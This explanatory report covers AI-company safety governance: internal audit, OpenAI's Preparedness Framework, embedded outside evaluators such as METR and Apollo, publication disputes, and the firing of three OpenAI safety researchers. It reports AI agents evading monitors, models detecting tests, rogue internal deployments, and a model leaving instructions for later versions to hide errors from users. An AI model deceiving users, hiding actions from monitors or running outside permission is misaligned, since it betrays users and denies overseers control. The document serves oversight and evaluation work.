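*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing", which reassures people without protecting them. The paper compares it to a business refusing an outside audit of its accounts because it has already checked them itself. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) similarly warns of "audit washing", and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out that internal audits work only as well as the company's goodwill allows.

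Manheim and colleagues also argue that if auditors report problems privately while engineers are still building a model, the company can fix each one quietly and carry on, so the audit helps development without acting as a check on it. Financial auditors report a material misrepresentation even after the company corrects it, because a company that misled them once may have done so elsewhere. Manheim and colleagues want AI auditors to do the same with safety failures. In the worked example, even if the company appoints a new owner for the package agent an hour after the auditor's call, her report should still record the nine weeks without one.

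Schuett replies that internal and outside audits complement each other. He accepts that executives can capture an internal unit, so he also wants outside auditors and, eventually, regulation. Manheim and colleagues would "ideally" have both kinds of audit, with common standards and reporting lines that reach outside the company. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much an internal audit can prove, and to whom. A board can use one to find agents without owners, but the public has little reason to accept one as proof that a company is safe, especially if the company decides which findings to publish.

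Outside audits also have problems. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed the literature on audits of whole AI systems and found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals, and over half the documents didn't specify who the auditor should be. Without an agreed standard, an outside auditor could also appear to scrutinize a system without doing so. Manheim and colleagues would set up a permanent board to write audit standards and keep them current. Brundage and colleagues would go further and let an oversight body inspect auditors, withdraw their credentials and fine them.

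One of the sample tests that Gomez and colleagues list would help a board tell whether a control is real or only for show. The auditor looks for documented cases in which the company's safety framework stopped or substantially changed a decision. A board could ask whether internal audit has ever done the same. If the unit has worked for two years without delaying a launch or annoying an executive, the company may have been very well run, but the directors should probably suspect that the auditors are avoiding difficult questions.

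### Who is answerable on paper

OpenAI sets out its division of responsibility in the second version of its safety framework. OpenAI (2026) still described this document in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, although a rewrite was under way by August. The table gives the main posts in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and its provisions for replacing the people in them:

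| Post or body | Duty | Provision for a vacancy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Oversees the framework, reviews evidence on each model it covers and recommends what to do | Executives appoint members for one-year terms and may reappoint them for continuity |
| Chair of the group | Makes the group's final decisions and coordinates urgent responses | Executives appoint the chair, and the post should rotate. No deputy |
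| Head of the safety organisation | Oversees the framework together with the group | None |
| Chief executive | Makes the final decision on release and accepts any remaining risk | May designate somebody else |
| Safety and Security Committee of the board | Reviews decisions and can demand reports. The board can reverse a decision | None |

When OpenAI's head of safety systems left in July 2026, the framework's decision-making section had no rule for who should act. OpenAI appointed an interim successor, so the gap may have been short. A vacant chair could matter more in an emergency, because the framework requires the chair to work with executives on an immediate response.

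Under the framework, executives can decide without the advisory group, and OpenAI states that the group can't "filibuster". A vacancy in the group's chair therefore wouldn't delay a release, but it also means that a launch could go ahead while nobody chaired the group. A safer rule would let a deputy act at once and require a second signature from the board committee until executives filled the post.

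In the framework, OpenAI also commits to documenting the reports that the advisory group receives, along with the group's decisions and reasoning, so a new chair could read why her predecessor accepted a risk. However, the 2025 version lowered the priority of safety drills in favour of continuous testing of safeguards, although drills are one of the easiest ways to discover that emergency calls still go to someone who has left.

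The advisory group is not a substitute for internal audit, because the executives it advises choose its members and it helps run the process an auditor would examine. The board committee is more independent, but under the framework it gets reports and information from those same executives. An audit unit would give the committee a second source of information.

Anthropic has a responsible scaling officer, who oversees its safety policy. A post held by one person needs a deputy more urgently than a committee does, because a committee's other members can carry on when one leaves. Schuett reports that Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the policy and that a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, could elect and remove some directors. At Google DeepMind, he found a Responsibility and Safety Council that dealt mostly with the company's ethical principles. He saw no sign of a chief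 risk officer or a board risk committee at the leading developers, though he had only public information.

### Disclosed audits and stock-exchange rules

Companies have published little about internal checks on their safety controls. As of December 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that anyone was providing assurance about developers' overall governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. The nearest example they discuss is from 2025, when Anthropic's internal stress-testing team reviewed a company report on the risk that a model might sabotage Anthropic's work. METR, an outside organization, reviewed the report separately. According to Schuett, Anthropic set up the stress-testing team to show how its alignment methods could fail. This work is valuable but narrower than checking whether every agent has an owner.

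If OpenAI goes public, it will probably need an internal audit function or face investors who expect one. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have such a function, which they may outsource, and Gomez and colleagues describe it as standard at listed companies generally.

Such a unit might have little to do with AI safety, however. Schuett notes that internal audit has traditionally focused on finance. Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta have been listed for years, but his earlier work found that internal auditors at the big technology companies often neglected AI's risks to society. A newly listed AI company could satisfy the exchange with auditors who check its revenue figures without reviewing the alert queue. To get the queue reviewed, the board would have to include it in the audit plan and pay for auditors who can understand the alerts.

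## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Some of the people who can understand those alerts work for outside evaluators. Until recently, these evaluators mostly tested models remotely, shortly before release. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six people from METR had office space, laptops and access to its internal systems, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. Someone who works inside a company for months can read its alerts, question its staff and notice when a control stops working. Evaluators have to negotiate with each company over how much of this they may do and how much they may tell the public.

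### From testing finished models to access inside companies

OpenAI has given outsiders early versions of its models since GPT-4. It says external evaluators do open-ended testing with their own methods, and that for GPT-5 they examined areas such as long autonomous tasks, deception and cyberattacks. Evaluators' access to GPT-4 was limited, though. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early assessment of that model by the Alignment Research Center, from which METR later split off. According to the assessment, the evaluators would have needed to test the version OpenAI launched and train it further themselves to judge its risks reliably. METR had run informal pilots with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not yet have formal arrangements for access.

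A test before public release also comes too late if staff are already using the system. In a January 2025 post, METR argued that such tests do not manage risk adequately, because models can be dangerous before they are released.

Limited access is a bigger problem when models can recognise tests. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for scheming (secretly working against their developers' intentions), concludes that evaluators therefore need deeper access. For example, a model may leave a password file alone because it detects a test. Its training records might show that it once earned a high score for opening such a file, but an evaluator who can only send the model questions can't see those records.

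Apollo Research wants outsiders to review training runs. A company that says it never rewarded deception may be unwilling to publish its training data to prove it. An independent reviewer can read the data in confidence and publish only the conclusion, which makes the claim more credible without helping competitors. Apollo also argues that investigating scheming probably takes different skills from building models. Since detecting scheming doesn't give any company a better product, one specialist organisation could do this work for several developers if such reviews become normal practice.

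The argument seems sound, though Apollo would benefit from more of this work. Apollo also concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders can feasibly learn. After a wave of departures, the developer may have lost some of that knowledge.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader inspection, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and shared unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI. Because METR assessed companies rather than individual models, and didn't tie the work to any release, it could examine things a model test leaves out, such as whether anyone monitors the agents once staff begin using them.

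METR mainly asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards). It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to find and stop it.

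The four companies' controls apparently couldn't rule out a small rogue deployment, which is worrying. METR also expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. The attack on Hugging Face in July makes that warning look well founded, although it wasn't quite what METR had described, because OpenAI had started the agents itself.

Some of the evidence about controls came from a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's agent monitoring and security systems and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities. An Anthropic employee had proposed the exercise separately from the four-company assessment.

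The companies couldn't veto the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements. However, each company decided which of its unpublished information METR could include, and any of the four could withdraw without METR telling the public.

METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships influenced the work. It set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no obvious reason to doubt them. But a director at one of the four companies couldn't have learned from the public report whether her company's monitoring was the weakest.

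### Two investigations at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research got a closer look at OpenAI that summer. Their investigation of the Hugging Face attack began as a two-day visit and grew to six days over three visits. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters report, says the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. They relied on OpenAI to fill those gaps. With standing access, they might have found the missing transcripts themselves and had time to check more of the analysis they delegated to AI agents.

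OpenAI redacted unpublished information from the resulting report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments, though they said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them, but admitted that their worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced their drafting and redactions.

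Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each also sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers on site, where they worked on company devices that never left the building. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide many of their actions from the monitors.

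OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company says it has fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this. Evaluators could check the fixes fairly easily on a later visit by trying the same attacks again.

In both this pilot and the one at Anthropic, one or two outsiders found new faults in three weeks. This is good evidence that evaluators can test a monitor effectively if they can see how it works. It is weaker evidence of how good the companies' monitoring is overall, because the published summaries omit most of the detail needed to judge how serious the faults were.

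### The September pledges and the dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI laboratories and letting them publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to give evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI also said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

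Three weeks later, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors. One source said the negotiators had discussed having company employees observe the evaluators at work and stopping anyone from working inside two AI companies at once.

AI companies understandably fear that sharing sensitive material with outside evaluators could expose it to attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive in either case, but a company would want to know more before sharing its training code.

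A trade secret may also be evidence of danger. For example, a new training method could be valuable to a competitor and also explain why a model hides its mistakes. If the company removes the method from the evaluators' report, readers will learn that the model hides mistakes but not why, and other developers may repeat the error.

Both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't accurately describe all of the company's discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. But Anthropic reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. In the summer pilot, though, METR and Redwood couldn't disclose redactions independently.

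Evaluators had published their own demands. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. METR followed on 14 October with proposed terms for developers. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the terms include private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's view that evaluators should ideally have "codebase and infrastructure access comparable to what an employee studying similar questions" would have.

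Private interviews are especially important for finding out what knowledge a company has lost, because an engineer who thinks her team no longer understands its own monitor is unlikely to say so in front of her manager.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. It is developing three tiers of access, as CNA reports:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
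|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may dispute publicly | None named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

The six METR researchers can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. This informal sharing may be more valuable than the system access, because people are more likely to mention unwritten knowledge over lunch than in a formal interview.

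Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. The first two exclusions are easy to defend, but withholding the architecture could matter for safety, as the worries about Astra's reported design suggest. METR could still test whether an Anthropic model's written reasoning matches its behaviour, but it might have trouble explaining a bad result without knowing the architecture.

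Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. METR told Reuters that its report would describe the limits of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. These terms come close to what METR had proposed and what Amodei had promised.

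The other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, before the two companies had agreed on what Faculty could see or how it would report. Faculty's planned work includes model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. Anthropic is also talking to Hugging Face.

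### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November. It offered evaluators some of the same resources its researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training. What each one gets depends on the task. The table combines OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, with details from Mother Jones:

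| Evaluator | Task | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within that run. A further test of OpenAI's monitors has preliminary agreement |
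| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Sees only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Study models' inner workings to help monitor training and correct faults | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is the best documented. Apollo will examine four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their safeguards, that demanding tests don't provoke them to do so, that they haven't tried it during internal use, and that people could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, left instructions advising later versions of itself to hide errors from users.

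The claim about internal use will be hard to confirm, because Apollo depends on OpenAI's logs and monitors for much of the evidence. If an agent did something harmful in an unrecorded part of the network, Apollo could search every file OpenAI gave it and still find no evidence of it.

OpenAI limits Apollo's evaluation to agreed claims, models and time periods. OpenAI can withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but may speak only to those OpenAI selects. OpenAI would therefore have to agree before Apollo could interview the two employees who warned about weak monitoring in 2026.

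Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer said her team stopped reading one type of alert in June, Apollo could check the alert log and publish the finding if the log showed it. If she said that nobody left on the team understands the alerts, no log would prove it, and Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

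A company has reason to want a rule like this, since employees can be mistaken or hold grudges. But the rule makes evidence of lost tacit knowledge the hardest to publish, because an evaluator is most likely to hear about that loss in conversation.

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose credible evaluators, but he argues that the agreements don't fulfil Altman's promise of employee-level access. He also notes that OpenAI linked them to its commitments under the White House accord without mentioning its stronger pledge of 12 September, which makes the company look as if it is retreating from that pledge. He hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access.

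Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, is harsher. It objects that OpenAI often approves each member of an evaluator's team and gives the four evaluators very different amounts of access. It also cites a footnote in which OpenAI itself acknowledged that METR's work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, with more embedded work to follow. It also says the access lets evaluators look for failures it hasn't anticipated. This is partly true, because METR can search the chosen training run however it likes and Apollo can publish a conclusion that OpenAI dislikes.

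Mowshowitz still seems right about the pledge. An OpenAI employee who found a fault in one model could ask a colleague whether another model had it too, but Apollo would need OpenAI's permission to examine a second model that its agreement didn't cover. Under the published terms, METR has much more freedom to investigate like this at Anthropic.

### Whether evaluators can replace lost staff

An outside evaluator can remember a company's past safety work after the staff responsible for it have left. METR has published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, including two on the August 2026 report. If someone who wrote the first report resigned, METR could still compare Anthropic's current arguments with the earlier ones and ask why something had changed. It is less certain that evaluators who work only on company devices could do this. The two researchers in OpenAI's summer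 pilot probably had to leave most of their notes behind.

Evaluators can also question a decision in public, which is difficult for an employee. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and said that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of answering them accurately.

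But METR needed help from people inside Anthropic to reach this judgement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the unpublished evidence behind the earlier review: five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. If the people who wrote the section had left, someone else would have had to answer those questions, perhaps by reading the same documents as METR.

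The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, says that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but don't replace it, because internal teams have deep knowledge of their systems. The companies have an interest in this view because it keeps outsiders in a supporting role. But Apollo, an outside evaluator that would benefit from a larger role, says much the same about training runs.

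The announced terms also don't put evaluators in charge of daily monitoring. No published agreement requires METR to respond to a severe alert or lets METR stop the agent. If evaluators did run the monitoring, they would have to judge their own work, as internal auditors would if they ran the operations they audit. Goodfire comes closest to filling a staff role, because it will help OpenAI's researchers watch training runs and fix what goes wrong. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and it would be a poor basis for an independent verdict on the same training runs.

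The team's small size is another limitation. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and to leave important things unread. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks, but Krell points out that those examiners work in larger teams and draw on decades of established practice.

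Six people can still learn a lot by sampling. The invented company in the monitoring example had 24 reviewers and about 1,018 alerts a day. Six evaluators working at the same speed could read only 288 of them, even if they did nothing else. Instead, two of them could reread 100 dismissed alerts a day. The table shows how many dangerous sessions they would expect to find among alerts that the company's reviewers had wrongly dismissed:

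| Time spent sampling | If the company's reviewers are experienced | If they are all new |
|---|---|---|
| 6 days | About 0.5 | About 3 |
| 20 days | About 2 | About 11 |

The difference could easily be chance after six days, but after 20 the evaluators would have good grounds to tell the board that the reviewers were missing too much. Standing access is therefore much more useful than a short visit for showing this. However, the calculation assumes that the evaluators recognise every dangerous session they read. They would first have to learn what normal activity looks like at that company, and experienced reviewers would be the best people to teach them.

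Outside evaluators lose staff too. METR changed its executive director in 2024 and moved another leader to head its research. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes recent hires, including researchers from leading PhD programmes and an experienced chief operating officer. These changes don't show that METR has a turnover problem, and it needs more staff to take on more companies. But a new evaluator has to learn how a company's systems work, just as a new employee does. If METR's six people at Anthropic left after a year, their replacements would also need a handover, and the colleagues who knew Anthropic's systems best might no longer be there to help.

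### Who pays the evaluators

METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, but it says companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens for free use of their models. Donors cover much of its remaining costs. In August 2026, METR reported receiving commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, so losing a company's goodwill would probably hurt it less than it would hurt a small firm.

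Other evaluators have commercial ties. According to Stan Ventures, OpenAI compensates assessors with money or subsidised computing, and says that payment never depends on whether the results are favourable. That removes the most direct incentive to report good results, but a firm that hopes for another contract still has a reason to please OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator isn't in an ideal position to criticise a company that might still want to buy it.

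Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent, because the company also controls access. METR took no fee for its work on the Frontier Risk Report but still made compromises because it wanted to preserve relationships. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". An evaluator that loses access to one of the few leading companies can't find another client with the same models.

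Company-issued laptops make it harder for evaluators to take secrets away, but they may also let the company see what the evaluators are doing. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators need privacy too, for instance to keep their test questions secret. If a company knew which 20 attacks an evaluator planned to stage, it could adjust the monitor to catch those 20 and learn little about how the monitor handles other attacks. Evaluators could reduce this risk by using their own computers to prepare the attacks, then bringing the attacks in on the day of the test.

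Common rules would give evaluators a stronger position in negotiations. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions one attempt, a standard called AEF-1 that covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. If every leading developer had to accept such a standard, evaluators wouldn't have to soften their reports to be allowed to stay longer. The rules could also set a minimum term. Apollo has four months at OpenAI, and may spend much of that time learning how the company's systems work. A fixed two-year term that the company couldn't end over an unwelcome report would give evaluators time to learn the systems and less reason to worry about offending the company.

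## Former staff as auditors and witnesses

Someone who has just left an AI company knows systems that a new evaluator would need months to learn. She may also be willing to say things her former colleagues wouldn't risk saying. But her contract restricts what she can reveal, and her knowledge starts to go out of date the day she leaves.

The engineer who raised an alert threshold to 80 and left in April can use what she knows in at least five ways. The table shows what usually applies in the United States, although contracts differ.

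| Route | What she may pass on | What happens as the systems change |
|---|---|---|
| Joining an evaluator | Skills, opinions and public facts. Company secrets only if the company shares them with the evaluator | Details of particular tools date quickly, but her sense of what to ask lasts longer |
| Testifying to lawmakers | Opinions and public facts, plus anything a law protects or a subpoena requires | Her account of past events stays useful, but she can't say whether the company has fixed a fault since |
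| Publishing | Opinions and public facts | General warnings last, but she can't keep them up to date from the inside |
| Reporting to a regulator | Confidential evidence of a suspected offence, if she reports it in the way the law allows | Evidence of an old offence remains evidence, but the regulator has to obtain newer records itself |
| Advising her old employer | Anything she learned there | She can catch up by reading current records |

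A confidentiality agreement covers the company's information but not an employee's general skill. The engineer couldn't tell METR that the threshold is 80, but she could suggest that METR ask every company when it last changed its alert thresholds and why, because any experienced monitoring engineer might ask that. The line between a secret and a skill is often unclear, though, so a cautious person will probably withhold more than she has to.

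Her old employer could learn the most from her with the least trouble. Her successor could have phoned her in June and learned within ten minutes that the threshold was meant to be temporary. A company could arrange such calls by paying former staff to give a few hours of advice a month. The arrangement would work badly after an angry departure.

Former staff who testify can give the public details that a company wouldn't volunteer. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen models including GPT-4. His testimony is evidence of how OpenAI protected its models at the time, but he couldn't know whether the company later closed every gap.

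Lawmakers need former staff as witnesses because a company's own answers can leave things out. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a complaint from Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats about OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar. The lawmakers say the reply didn't mention that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack.

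### Moves to METR and AVERI

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 to join METR. He writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He hopes to show that independent checks are possible, which he thinks would change the companies' incentives. He also wants companies to report incidents and near misses under stricter rules, and to let outsiders verify that they follow adequate safety frameworks.

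Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team at about the same time, also for METR, and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026), he plans to study how misalignment arises in training and whether current measures against it are sufficient. He can pursue both questions at METR without revealing anything confidential about Google.

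Benton and Engels bring METR recent experience of how two of the companies work. If METR sent Benton to Anthropic as an evaluator, his confidentiality agreement would be less of an obstacle, because Anthropic would give METR access to much of the same material. He would know roughly what documents to ask for and who could explain them. At OpenAI, he would have to learn the systems from scratch, and he couldn't tell his colleagues there how Anthropic had solved the same problem.

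METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only a closed group inside METR may see. The restrictions limit leaks, but what a new recruit or a colleague learns at one company may also never reach the people assessing another.

After leaving OpenAI, Miles Brundage founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works out how outsiders should audit AI companies and advocates for such audits, but doesn't conduct them. What he knew about OpenAI's models in 2024 is of little use now. His experience advising executives and the board is probably more useful, since auditors still have to find out whether warnings reach the people who can act on them.

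### Expertise and closeness to a former employer

Former employees know where to look, but they have friends at the company and may share its assumptions. Benton might find it hard to be severe about the work of Evan Hubinger, the well-known alignment researcher who managed him at Anthropic, while someone who left in anger might be too harsh. Benton openly criticizes the whole industry and thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck, so a reader could suspect him of bias for or against the company.

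People also move from evaluators to companies. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI, which Apollo is now assessing.

US financial auditing has separate rules for people who move from auditor to client and for those who move from client to auditor. Congress passed a one-year cooling-off rule for the first kind of move in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. An accounting firm may not audit a listed company if that company's chief executive or a senior finance officer worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the year before the new audit began. The rule is meant to stop auditors from going easy on a former colleague, or on a company that might hire them.

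An employee who moves from a client to its auditor faces no fixed waiting period, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) bars her from any audit that covers a period when she worked for the client. An accountant who left in August can help audit the following year's accounts, but not the accounts for the year she left.

The same principle would bar Benton from METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report but let him work on later ones. This seems better suited to AI than a ban of a year or more on any contact with the former employer. Accounting methods change slowly, but knowledge of how a company monitors its agents could lose most of its value within a year. METR could also let a former employee suggest where to look and have someone else draw the conclusions.

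Former staff who still own company shares have a financial conflict of interest that neither a waiting period nor recusal from old work removes. If an evaluator holds $2 million of her former employer's stock and a damaging report would reduce its value by 5%, publishing the report would cost her $100,000, however long ago she left. She could sell the shares, but staff of private companies can often sell only when the company arranges a sale.

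METR commits to reducing conflicts of interest where possible and disclosing any that remain in its company assessments. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) also describes a conflict-of-interest policy, but it argues that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work, whereas METR refuses payment for its risk assessments. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but when an evaluator has large holdings in a company, a better rule would be for them to sell or stay off assessments of that company.

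Some people avoid a financial stake in their former employer by leaving before their equity vests. Jacob Coxon, whose public resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 set off a wide debate about AI risk, told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity vested. He therefore no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation. That makes his warning more likely to be sincere, though not more likely to be correct.

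### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI fired him, Balesni and Jasmine Wang about five weeks after METR published its findings. By 1 October, outlets including Common Dreams had covered the dismissals (*'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, 2026).

Korbak, Wang and Balesni described their work in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and made it public on 8 October. The table draws on that letter.

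| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Earlier post |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Monitoring of chains of thought, including the cause of its decline in Astra-class models. Co-author of the company's safety strategy | Anthropic |
| Jasmine Wang | Joint lead of the safety cases programme | Team leader at the UK AI Security Institute |
| Mikita Balesni | Alignment evaluations, monitoring of chains of thought and part of the Hugging Face investigation | Apollo Research |

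All three had also taken public positions on safety. Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can keep up, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that used the term. Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper, written with people from several companies, on preserving developers' ability to read models' reasoning.

#### The investigation

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Hindustan Times article carrying a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of what led to the dismissals. In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that would hide more of a model's reasoning. Balesni circulated it at OpenAI and by August had helped write a similar one. He says he discussed this second proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He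 also says he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised the two to discuss it.

Over the same months, OpenAI staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, who oversees research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outsiders, according to OpenAI. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry, and METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the agents' logs. Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

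On 1 September the news site The Information published claims about Astra's design, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some chats with Greenblatt used disappearing messages. A week later, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

#### The two accounts

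OpenAI published its explanation on 9 October, and Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the text. The company said the three researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they described in their letter. It gave no details of that breach and said it generally keeps employment matters private.

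The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason for the firing. Korbak says OpenAI cited the way he communicated with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he replied that "talking to METR was my job" and that he believed the real reason was his warnings about the loss of monitoring. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, which carries an NPR report, quotes Balesni saying that OpenAI objected to how much he spoke to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI told her it was for repeatedly accessing an executive's email.

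| Point in dispute | OpenAI's position | The researchers' position |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | They were clear, and the three broke them more than once | Staff were still developing policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went on |
| Contact with outsiders | The misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluation group | They never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, and were not The Information's source |
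| Signal | The company hadn't approved its use, but this wasn't the only reason | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice, according to Korbak |
| The executive's email | Wang's access wasn't itself the problem | Wang had asked IT to remove access she no longer needed. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes |
| Safety advocacy | The company has never fired anyone for raising concerns | The stated reasons are a pretext, and former colleagues are now afraid to speak |

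Greenblatt, who has since joined METR's staff, denies giving confidential information to The Information. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

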